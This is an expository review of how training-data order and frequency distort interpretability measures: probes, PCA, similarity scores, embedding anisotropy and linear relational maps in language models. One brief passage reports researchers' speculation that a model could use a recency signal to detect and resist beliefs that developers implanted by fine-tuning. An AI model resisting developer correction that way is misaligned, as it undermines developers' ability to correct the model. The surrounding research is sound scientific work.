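
Developers usually shuffle training data so that its order won't matter, but networks still learn some things before others, and many training recipes use different data in different stages. Learning order could mislead researchers by making a feature look more or less important than it is. The activations could also carry a trace of this order, which researchers might mistake for a representation of something else, such as truth.

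### Early learning and the size of a feature

The best evidence on size comes from the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to report one easy and one hard feature of its binary inputs:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

To measure how much of the activation each one took up, the experimenters ran a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activation from the feature. With $h$ the activation minus its average, and $\hat{W}$ the best linear predictor, the variance explained is

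$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{W} f\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}$$

They fitted $\hat{W}$ on one set of inputs and computed $R^2$ on another. In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the easy feature has an $R^2$ of 0.9 and the hard one 0.1, although a probe could read either perfectly.

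The real network was similarly lopsided. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Some of the easy feature's advantage existed before training, since a linear probe could read the feature from the same layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But its share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

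Lampinen and colleagues compared three training schedules, with ten seeds each, to see how much of the gap between the easy and hard features was due to order. The first trained the network on both features at once. The second added the hard feature only after the network had learned the easy one, which made little difference because the network learns the easy feature first anyway. The third started with the hard feature, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

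The networks behaved similarly under all three schedules, so this is a fairly clean case of training history changing a representation while behaviour stays the same. However, a feature taught first also gets more training in total, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of order from the effect of the amount of training.

### Why order explains only part of the gap

A network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. Suppose it has to output whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true. It could compute "at least one" and "both" and combine them, or it could compute "$X$ without $Y$" and "$Y$ without $X$". These methods produce different intermediate quantities, and a regression on the final answer misses much of the variance those quantities account for.

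Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave each of the 16 possible patterns of $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ its own indicator and regressed the activations on all of them. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression captures every intermediate step that uses only those inputs. The gap was still large when the network had learned both features together, but when it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished or, in some cases, slightly favored the hard feature.

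So closing the gap took both changes. The second measure favors the hard feature, though, because it counts everything the layer represents about those four inputs, including anything the network doesn't use to compute the sum.

The feature that a network learns first does not always end up larger. Image classifiers trained to report colour, texture and shape learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. Colour dominated the last pooling layer in convolutional networks without residual connections, but shape dominated in ResNets, which have them. That preference for shape went away when the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could also reverse the bias in the simple network. With Adam and a moderate dropout rate, the hard feature ended up slightly larger. In transformers, features that the model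 had to output earlier generally took up more variance. A researcher who finds a large feature in an unfamiliar network therefore can't infer that the network learned it early, let alone that it matters more than the others.

### Effects on common methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, so it finds large features first. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features moved the hard one into later components.

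They expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to have the same weakness, because the training objective penalises reconstruction error. In the two-coordinate example, dropping the easy feature adds 9 to an SAE's error, compared with 1 for the hard feature. They didn't train any SAEs to check this.

Similarity scores can also mislead. RSA, which Lan and colleagues applied to feature directions, can also compare how far apart two networks place the same inputs. In the example, the squared distance is 36 between two inputs that differ only in the easy feature and 4 between two that differ only in the hard one, so the easy feature largely determines the score. In the experiments, two networks that both computed sums mod 2 could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave qualitatively similar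 results.

This weakens the argument from universality. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separately trained models may score as similar because they have all learned the easiest features, which dominate the score. Another possible explanation they give, a more hopeful one, is that efficient computation and the dynamics of learning really push networks towards the same representations. The scores that Lan and colleagues reported for Gemma and Pythia fit either explanation.

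A probe can also rely more on the larger of two features. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the network's activations to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. Tests on data where the features disagreed showed that the classifiers relied much more on the easy one when both features were highly predictive.

The example's arithmetic may explain this. Suppose a linear probe should output 1 when both coordinates are positive, and is trained with a typical penalty that favours small weights. The smallest weights that work are 0.3 for the easy feature and 0.1 for the other, so the easy feature contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the output and the other contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. When the two disagree, the output therefore follows the easy feature.

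A truth probe could fail in this way if the labels used to fit it coincide with another property. Whether it tracks truth or the other property would depend partly on which the network represents more strongly. Learning order can change their relative strength, so it might also change what the probe detects. This effect on the probe is an inference, since the experiment did not compare probes on networks with different training orders.

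### Small features can matter just as much

This is a problem because a feature with low variance can still be important, as Lampinen and colleagues showed by intervening on the network's activations. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, unless they used an extremely large multiple of the hard feature's vector.

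The hard feature needed a smaller change because it is smaller. In the example, flipping the easy coordinate means moving it by 6, and flipping the hard one means moving it by 2. So a feature that explained a twentieth of the variance controlled its output as completely as one that explained half.

In this case, an experiment on the finished network gave the right answer, which defenders of finished-model research might take as support. The follow-up accepts that interventions can confirm what a feature does, but denies that they show an account is complete. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on using regression, PCA or clustering, and if those methods miss a feature, nobody will test it. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, so that the first looks like the only mechanism.

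Lampinen and colleagues also consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, because the differences in size reflect real differences in what the network computes and have real consequences, such as affecting how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. They have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that researchers still draw skewed conclusions when they treat variance as importance, whatever the pattern is called.

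That seems right, but it matters more for some claims than others. It doesn't threaten the claim that "this direction controls the answer about $A$", but it does threaten claims like "we have found everything that controls this model's answers", which safety cases sometimes need.

A better metric alone probably won't solve the problem. A metric that ignored variance would weight noise and signal equally, and in this network all but two dimensions of the layer are irrelevant to the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues recommend cataloguing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and then checking which behaviours the known features fail to explain. This is easy for a network with two outputs but very hard for a language model.

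### Reading the time of learning from activations

In those experiments, order changed the size of features that the network needed anyway. Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether activations also carry information about the order itself.

The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, in six stages (fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow dataset). Each stage covered a separate group of roughly 2,600 famous people, with four question-and-answer pairs about each person, and the model went through every pair five times. They replaced the names with meaningless aliases so that the model couldn't connect the people with anything from its original training. After fine-tuning, they asked the model questions in a form it hadn't seen during fine-tuning, such as what an alias means, and averaged the activations for each stage's aliases. They call these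 averages centroids.

The six centroids lay on a nearly straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane. The plane's horizontal axis was the average difference between the first and last centroids, which partly determined the positions of those two but not of the middle four. The same order appeared in two further fine-tuning runs that were not used to construct the axis, where random placement would give the right order once in 720 tries. Even an axis based only on stages 5 and 6 put the earlier stages in order.

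The line's straightness depends on the projection, and in another plane it bends slightly. The signal is also faint, since the plane that best fits the centroids contains only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. In a version with two stages, a plot of the activations' own top two principal components showed the early and late aliases completely mixed together. PCA would therefore miss a signal like this, although a probe can find it.

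Logistic regression probes distinguished stage 1 from stage 6 with over 90% accuracy on aliases held out from probe training. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring stages, and lower for early pairs than for recent ones. The signal was strongest in the second half of the layers, at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question.

Accuracy fell to 50% when the experimenters shuffled the probe's labels, when they used a model without fine-tuning, and when they mixed all six datasets from the start. The last control is the most informative because the model saw the same facts but in no particular order, so the signal depends on the order and not on the facts.

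The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, also reports the effect in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, accuracy was about 85%. The effect also persisted when the model saw each example only once. The original team ran all of these replications, and no independent group appears to have published one yet.

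### What the direction measures

This direction may reflect other quantities that change along with training order. To separate some of them, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets as a seventh stage. That dataset's centroid moved to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't measure when an alias first appeared in training. Training one stage for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its centroid further towards the recent end, so the amount of training matters too.

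Aliases that the model had never seen sat at the opposite end from the most recent ones. This connects the result to a 2024 finding by Ferrando and colleagues that models have an internal signal for whether an entity is known. An axis that Krasheninnikov and colleagues built only from the difference between seen and unseen aliases also put the six stages in the right order. The known-entity signal may therefore be a coarse reading of a graded one. The experimenters acknowledge that both signals may instead reflect something like confidence.

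One simple candidate is strength of memory. In an invented example, if each stage gives its own aliases a strength of 1 and halves the strength of all the others, then after six stages the strengths are 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, from oldest to newest. Unseen aliases are at 0, beyond the oldest stage. The gaps are widest between the most recent stages, which matches both the spacing of the real centroids and the pattern of probe accuracy. Retraining on an old dataset would move it back to the top of this order, and longer training could plausibly move it higher still.

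The experiment with mixed data fits this account poorly. After the six stages, the experimenters trained the model for 30 more epochs on all the data shuffled together. That is as many training examples as 36 of the original stages, so if the differences halved with each stage's worth of training, they would have become too small to measure. But the centroids stayed in order. Probe accuracy for stage 1 against stage 6 fell to about 63%, mostly within the first few epochs, and then stayed roughly level. (In a version with more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", it fell from about 80% to about 60%.) Some of the signal seems to fade with further training, while the rest persists.

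The probe may instead detect a general side effect of recent training, such as larger activations or more confident predictions. The experimenters tested this on a model trained in two stages. At one token position, the average length of the activation vector was 11.31 for both stages, yet probes still reached about 70% accuracy. The experimenters then trained some probes on subsets in which six activation statistics, including length and maximum value, had the same joint distribution in both stages, and others on random subsets of the same size. The probes trained on balanced subsets were less accurate than those trained on random subsets at only two of the last ten token positions.

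Balancing seven measures of the model's output, such as its entropy and its largest logit (the raw score for a possible next token), had a somewhat stronger effect on the same two positions. The researchers also sampled 20 continuations from each position and balanced measures of how uncertain and varied these were. This reduced the signal by several percentage points at most positions, but most of it remained.

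A short post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, proposes a related explanation. It fits a linear map from Llama-3.2-1B's activation at each token to the logit the model gave that token when predicting it. The map had an $R^2$ above 0.6 in the second half of the layers, except the last. If the model predicts recently learned text better, that difference alone might make recency readable from the activations.

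In one of the original controls, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the probabilities of the preceding tokens, among other backward-looking measures, and probe accuracy hardly changed at most positions. This makes the simplest version of the confidence explanation unlikely. It doesn't rule out confidence altogether, because they balanced each group of statistics separately, and a model's familiarity with a name could take forms that none of these measures capture.

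### A harmless residue or a usable signal

The direction may be a leftover. Gradient descent changes the weights only where a change would affect the loss, so training doesn't push the network to remove a difference between old and new aliases that doesn't affect its answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this is why the signal survived mixed training. They also trained without weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights and might have gradually removed the difference. They report no comparison with weight decay on, so its absence may partly explain why the signal persisted.

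Other work makes the leftover reading plausible by showing that a representation can outlast the behaviour it once supported. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly while representations drift slowly. One of its tests fits a probe only on sequences that follow the grammar rules kept in fine-tuning, then applies it to sequences that use deleted rules. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules, and in the same way as the kept ones.

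The main evidence that the model can use the signal is self-report. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the two-stage model to answer which stage an alias came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of this extra training. So the model's own layers can carry the information to an answer. But the extra training, much like fitting a probe, searches for whatever in the activations predicts the stage. The result shows that the model can learn to use the signal but isn't evidence that it did so before the extra training, and the experimenters don't claim that it did.

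They do suggest why a model might learn to track recency. If documents about one topic tend to arrive close together in training, knowledge from recent documents is more useful than older knowledge, so tracking recency would lower the loss. But developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which should remove this order. The direction probably existed before fine-tuning, because separate runs with different aliases produced nearly parallel lines. The explanation therefore requires some of the order in pretraining to have survived shuffling.

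To help settle this question, a researcher could teach a model one fact in an early stage and a conflicting one in a late stage, swap the activation along the recency direction, and see whether the model's answer changes. The September 2025 version of the paper reports no experiment that removes or swaps the direction, and it leaves the mechanism open. Slides by Krasheninnikov from March 2026 mention a mechanistic study of what the axis encodes.

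Either reading poses much the same danger for anyone who trains a truth probe. In the invented example of truth and timing, the probe needed only a readable direction that coincided with the labels. None of these experiments put recency and truth in competition, so they don't show whether a probe would rely on recency when truth was also available. The recency signal accounts for very little variance, and classifiers tend to favour large features, so the probe might well use a strongly represented truth feature instead.

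An auditor has more reason to care which reading is correct. If a model can use the signal, it might treat recently learned material differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that it could detect and resist beliefs that developers implanted by fine-tuning.

The signal also seems to be tied to entities more than to individual training examples. In another test, every entity appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes then identified which stage had contained a given question with only about 60% accuracy, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training.

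### Order in ordinary pretraining

These results all come from fine-tuning models with at most 8 billion parameters on artificial data. Pretraining is far longer and its data is usually shuffled, so it might not leave such a trace.

It does leave one in the outputs. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted a way to prove that one model derives from another. For a sample of training texts $x_i$, each seen at step $t_i$, they calculated the rank correlation

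$$\phi = \rho\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives the text, and $\mu_0(x_i)$ is the probability from an unrelated model, used to correct for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the order had no effect on the model's probabilities, $\phi$ should be close to zero. In Pythia and OLMo models, $\phi$ was reliably positive, because the models gave slightly higher probabilities to texts they had seen later.

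Like the fine-tuning result, the trace persists through further training. The order of the first epoch was still detectable in an OLMo model after 544 billion further tokens, and in another after 2.3 trillion. Small models that Kuditipudi and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs, with a new shuffle each time, kept traces of the order of many earlier epochs. But the correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and even 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in ranks. The p-values were tiny because the tests used very large numbers of texts. A direction that separated early from late pretraining text with close to 90% accuracy would be much more surprising.

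Their test also strongly suggests that EleutherAI trained pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, on data with duplicates, contrary to its documentation. Comparing it with other Pythia models to isolate the effect of duplicates would therefore have been invalid.

An older result seemed to rule such traces out. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, found memorised sequences spread evenly through training and concluded that order has little impact on memorisation. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, argues that the strict definition of memorisation probably hid the effect. A sequence counted only if the model reproduced it exactly, so a near miss and a complete failure looked the same, whereas probabilities capture small differences. (Potts is also an author of the provenance paper.)

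*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2026) tested the final weights of models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters on every training batch, in the order of training. How well a model did on a batch depended on when the batch appeared in training, and Bergsma and colleagues could predict the shape of this relationship in advance from the optimizer's settings. At least part of what looks like a timestamp may therefore be a predictable result of how training updates accumulate and fade.

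Nobody seems to have connected these results to activations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using a recency axis found by fine-tuning to look for the order of pretraining data. Open models with a published training order would allow a fairly direct test of this.

Order can also determine what a network learns in the first place. The earlier example with a single weight and two batches has a general form. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for batches $A$ and $B$ at the starting weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ the matrices that describe how those gradients change as the weights move. To leading order, training on $A$ and then $B$ differs from training on $B$ and then $A$ by

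$$\eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

When the data is shuffled, these differences point in random directions and largely cancel, but a consistent order can make them add up. Over 10,000 steps, differences of equal size add up to about 100 times a single one if their directions are random, and 10,000 times if they all point the same way.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case of data order affecting learning. A network was trained on arithmetic with remainders after division by 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. With two fixed data orders, accuracy reached 99.5% within 487 and 659 epochs, but when the same data was reshuffled each time, it was only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. The successful network represented numbers as combinations of waves, and the main frequency followed from the structure of the data order.

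The same frequency appeared with every seed, so repeating the run with new seeds would have falsely reassured a researcher. Still, the network trained on shuffled data never learned the task, so the networks being compared also differed in behaviour.

Data order can also change the behaviour of language models. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs that used the same examples in different orders. For one pair of datasets, training on a particular one last raised accuracy on a target task by 7.75 percentage points over shuffling. The paper predicts smaller effects when the data is mixed more finely.

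Pretraining looks more robust to data order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text in random order and under three curricula that sorted the text by linguistic measures. According to a statistical model of the training runs, all of them went through the same sequence of phases. The curricula changed how long each phase lasted and what data the model saw during it. Differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. Because sorting the text also changed when the models saw each source, the experiment can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from that of subject matter.

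## How often words and facts appear in the training data

Shuffling the training data changes its order but not how often each word or fact appears. A few words make up much of any large body of text, most words are rare, and some facts appear thousands of times as often as others. A measurement that seems to be about meaning may therefore partly reflect how common a word or fact was in the training data. Researchers first studied this problem closely in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and require little enough compute to retrain many times.

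### Gender bias in shuffled text

A static word embedding gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Programs such as GloVe and skip-gram learn these vectors from which words occur near each other, and social scientists use them to measure stereotypes in text. A common gender score for a word $x$ is

$$\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(v_x, v_a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(v_x, v_b)$$

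$A$ is a list of female words such as "she" and "daughter", $B$ is the matching list of male words, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A positive score means the word is closer to the female list.

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) found in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that gender bias scores computed from word vectors vary with word frequency. In GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia, common words tended to score as male and rare words as female. To test whether this was because common words appear in more male contexts, the researchers made five randomly shuffled versions of Wikipedia and trained new vectors on each. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its contexts, and with them any real gender associations. The scores still depended on frequency, and the effects were large for words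 that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

The likely reason is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. If vectors encode frequency as well as meaning, a very common word can end up closer to "he" just because both are common. A score computed directly from co-occurrence counts did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

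In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed how often "he" appeared in the training text. They randomly dropped sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, and retrained the vectors each time. "She" stayed almost as common as before. Dropping sentences at random shouldn't change the kinds of context in which "he" appears. Yet when "he" was rare enough, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler".

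The same team trained vectors on shuffled text with 78 combinations of method and settings, and similarity depended on frequency in all of them, so poorly chosen settings don't explain the problem either. When they applied PCA to skip-gram vectors, the top two components largely followed frequency, even when the vectors were trained on the original, unshuffled text. Someone looking for groups of related words in a plot of those components would mostly have seen differences in word frequency.

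### How token vectors end up in a narrow cone

Language models also have a vector for each token, called its output embedding $e_i$. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation $h$ with each $e_i$ and converts the resulting logits into probabilities $p_i$. In many trained models, these embeddings point in broadly the same direction, a property called anisotropy.

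A shared direction inflates cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If training adds 3 to the third coordinate of both, their similarity rises to 0.9, although the difference between them does not change.

The standard explanation of the cone starts from the gradient. When the correct next token is $t$, the gradient for token $i$'s embedding is

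$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the correct token's embedding towards $h$ and pushes every other embedding away from $h$, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Common tokens are often correct and get many pulls. Rare tokens get almost nothing but pushes, and they get them from the same activations, so they drift in similar directions.

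In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and froze the embeddings of the rarest 20% of tokens at their random starting values. They scored how evenly the embeddings spread out, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Freezing raised the score for the whole vocabulary from 0.29 to 0.74. Frozen random vectors would be spread out anyway, but the score for common tokens, which trained normally, also rose from 0.43 to 0.84. Training the rare tokens' embeddings therefore seems to make the common tokens' embeddings less evenly spread.

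Freezing made the model much worse at predicting rare tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore separated the pull on a rare token from two pushes, one from contexts where the next token is common and one from contexts where it is another rare token. The push from common-token contexts caused most of the damage. When they weakened the pushes on rare tokens and left the pull alone, evenness rose from 0.38 to 0.81 in their main experiment. Overall perplexity (a measure of prediction error) did not change, while perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75.

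This account leaves something out, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. The probabilities sum to 1, so the pushes and the pull cancel exactly:

$$\sum_i (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0$$

Under plain gradient descent, the output layer's updates can therefore move individual embeddings but not their average. Most large models use Adam instead, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, for embeddings, this running average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel out and the average embedding can move.

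Here is one step with invented numbers. Take $h = 1$ and three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ignore the learning rate, and leave out Adam's averaging of gradients over recent steps:

| Token | Relative frequency | Plain update | Adam's scaling | Scaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 100 | +0.5 | ×1 | +0.5 |
| Less common token | 25 | −0.3 | ×2 | −0.6 |
| Rare token | 1 | −0.2 | ×10 | −2.0 |
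| Sum | | 0 | | −2.1 |

The average embedding moves away from $h$, mostly because of the rare token. The proposed correction, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's running average with the mean over the whole vocabulary, so that all embeddings get the same scaling. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained a model with 2.6 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, once with each optimizer:

| | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
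|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.131 | 2.129 |
| Average accuracy on benchmarks | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Evenness of embeddings | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with human judgments of word similarity | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of embedding length with token frequency | −0.52 | 0.69 |

The two models perform almost equally well, but their embeddings look very different. This comparison is close to the counterfactual test for an artifact, though each model was trained only once. With a quarter of the data, Coupled Adam did slightly worse. The last row shows that evenly spread embeddings can still encode token frequency. Coupled Adam removed most of the shared shift, but embedding length became a better predictor of token frequency, and the relationship changed sign.

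The shared shift in the output embeddings doesn't affect the model's predictions. Adding the same vector $\mu$ to every output embedding changes every logit by the same amount, $\mu^\top h$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A researcher who compared these embeddings by cosine similarity would therefore be measuring something that has no effect on the model's choice of the next token. The shift can still have other effects. Many models also use these vectors as input embeddings, and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) links the cone to logits that grow out of control during training and recommends keeping the average embedding at zero.

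Frequency and Adam are only part of the explanation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models on text from the same collection and measured the effective rank of their output embeddings, roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings spread. Larger batches raised the effective rank and weaker weight decay lowered it. Models with almost the same loss could have very different effective ranks. The researchers also cite work attributing anisotropy to the transformer architecture itself. They advise comparing the geometry of models only when the training settings match.

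### Common facts and linear relations

Frequency may also affect how models represent facts. Researchers often call a relation such as "country to capital" linearly represented if a single linear map turns the model's activation for any country into the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues asked in 2025 whether this depends on how often the related terms appear together in the training data.

They used a method that Hernandez and colleagues had introduced, the linear relational embedding (LRE), which approximates the model's computation by

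$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the last token of the subject ("France"), and $o$ is the final activation, from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). To get $W$, the researcher measures how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ for eight example subjects and averages the results. The factor $\beta$ scales up the map because the plain average underestimates the best slope.

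Researchers score an LRE on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same answer as the model. Causality is how often a researcher can use the map to edit the subject's activation and get the intended new answer, such as making the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. Merullo and colleagues mostly relied on causality, because a model early in training may give nearly the same answer to everything, which makes high faithfulness easy to achieve.

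They searched for 10,000 terms in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, using the actual training batches. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. A text can mention both without stating the fact that connects them, but earlier work had found co-occurrence to be a fairly accurate stand-in. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, they had to use counts from whole documents.

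Across relations in the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. There also seemed to be a threshold above which average causality exceeded 0.9. Subject-object pairs had to co-occur more than about 1,100 times in the training data for GPT-J, 2,000 times for OLMo-7B and 4,400 times for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell.

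Merullo and colleagues repeated the measurements at eight checkpoints in OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Relations that had already passed the co-occurrence threshold at the earliest checkpoint were very likely to have a good linear map by then. So the number of co-occurrences so far mattered more than the stage of training, which counts against the idea that relations simply become linear as training goes on.

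A model can also recall facts accurately without representing the relation very linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that a model represents countries' capitals linearly but not stars' constellations. This difference may come from how often the pairs appeared in the training data, more than from anything about geography or astronomy. If the training data had mentioned each star with its constellation a few thousand times, the model might have represented that relation linearly too. The linear map for capitals is still real, since edits that use it change the model's answers.

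Merullo and colleagues mainly see the link as a way to study undisclosed training data. Many developers release a model's weights but not its data, and the quality of the model's linear maps might reveal what the data contained. They trained a regression on LRE scores and answer probabilities to predict how often an object had appeared, and tested it on relations they hadn't used to fit it. About 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than with answer probabilities alone.

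The regression also transferred between models to some extent. When fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it predicted frequency to within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, it did so for 49%, compared with 41%. Predicting how often a subject and object had appeared together was harder, and in OLMo the method barely beat guessing the average (68% against 67%). For now, the method gives a rough estimate of how common a term was but doesn't recover how often a subject and object appeared together, which is the quantity that best explains linearity.

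### How much frequency explains

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, which measured faithfulness for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness correlated with co-occurrence at 0.46, with object frequency at 0.57, and with subject frequency at only 0.14, which could easily be chance. They measured faithfulness instead of causality and used rank correlations, counts from whole documents, and a different selection of relations, so this isn't a straightforward failure to replicate.

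Faithfulness also has problems. At first, two relations with years as answers scored a perfect 1.0, because the tokenizer split off the space before the number and both the model and the linear map were predicting that space. The corrected scores were 0.74 and 0.79. In the relation linking people to their universities, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often match it without distinguishing one university from another.

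A better predictor of faithfulness was how strongly the model favors the answer when given only the subject, with no information about the relation. For example, Rohweder and colleagues estimated the model's likely continuations of "France is known for" and recorded how high its later answer about the capital ranked among them. This score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.78, after controlling for how many subjects share an answer and how likely the model is to produce the answer's first token in general.

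They conclude that linearity depends largely on the subject's representation and less on the relation. That may be right, but frequency could still be part of the explanation. A model presumably associates France with Paris because many texts mention them together, and the controls didn't include co-occurrence.

There is stronger evidence that linearity matters for what a model can do. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers to known relations with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned models to connect Paris with "crab", without explaining the rule, and tested whether the models also connected Munich with "crab". Across 70 relations, the accuracy of a linear probe on the original model predicted this generalisation, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models.

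The correlation stayed between 0.85 and 0.91 after controlling for how often the subjects appeared in a large public corpus, and between 0.70 and 0.82 after adding three more controls, including how well the model recalled the original facts. So a linear representation is more than a sign that its subjects were common. However, Mehri and Schütze didn't control for how often subjects and answers appeared together, which was a stronger predictor than subject frequency in Merullo and colleagues' study. Frequent co-occurrence could still produce the linear structure that later helps the model generalise.

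Frequency can play a role alongside other explanations. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour linear representations. This could explain why models use linear structure at all, and frequency helps explain which relations acquire it. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities more accurately than a search for their names, reports that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets. When a fact first appears and the form of its mentions may also matter.

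### Separating frequency from meaning

The easiest way to separate these explanations is frequency matching. A researcher sorts the test items into bands by their counts and takes the same number of items from each group in every band. To compare capitals with company headquarters, for example, she would use only pairs that co-occur about equally often. She would also match the eight examples used to fit each linear map. If capitals still had the better map, co-occurrence couldn't be the reason. The same method would suit a truth probe, because true statements probably appear more often than false ones. The test set would need to include obscure truths and popular misconceptions.

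Matching can go wrong when the groups barely overlap. If nearly all capitals appear more often than nearly all headquarters, the matched set will consist of obscure countries and famous companies, which may differ in other ways. The counts are also imperfect, since a search for "United States" misses "America".

I know of no published test of linear relations that used fully matched sets. Rohweder and colleagues came close by accident when they added 13 countries that are rarer in text to nine from the standard dataset. The model named all 22 capitals correctly, but the linear map produced the right capital for seven of the original nine countries and only five of the 13 added ones. Since the relation and the model's accuracy were the same for both groups, the drop suggests that frequency matters within a relation too, though the samples are tiny.

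Retraining with altered counts would be more convincing. Valentini and colleagues retrained static embeddings after removing sentences containing "he", and the scores changed as the frequency explanation predicts. Nobody seems to have done this for linear relations in a language model. An experimenter could fork a training run, add texts that mention particular stars with their constellations to one branch, and add unrelated texts to the other. Since the model can name constellations well without a good linear map, the branches might be comparable at equal accuracy. If only the branch with the star texts developed a good map, that would show that frequency is a cause and not merely a correlate.

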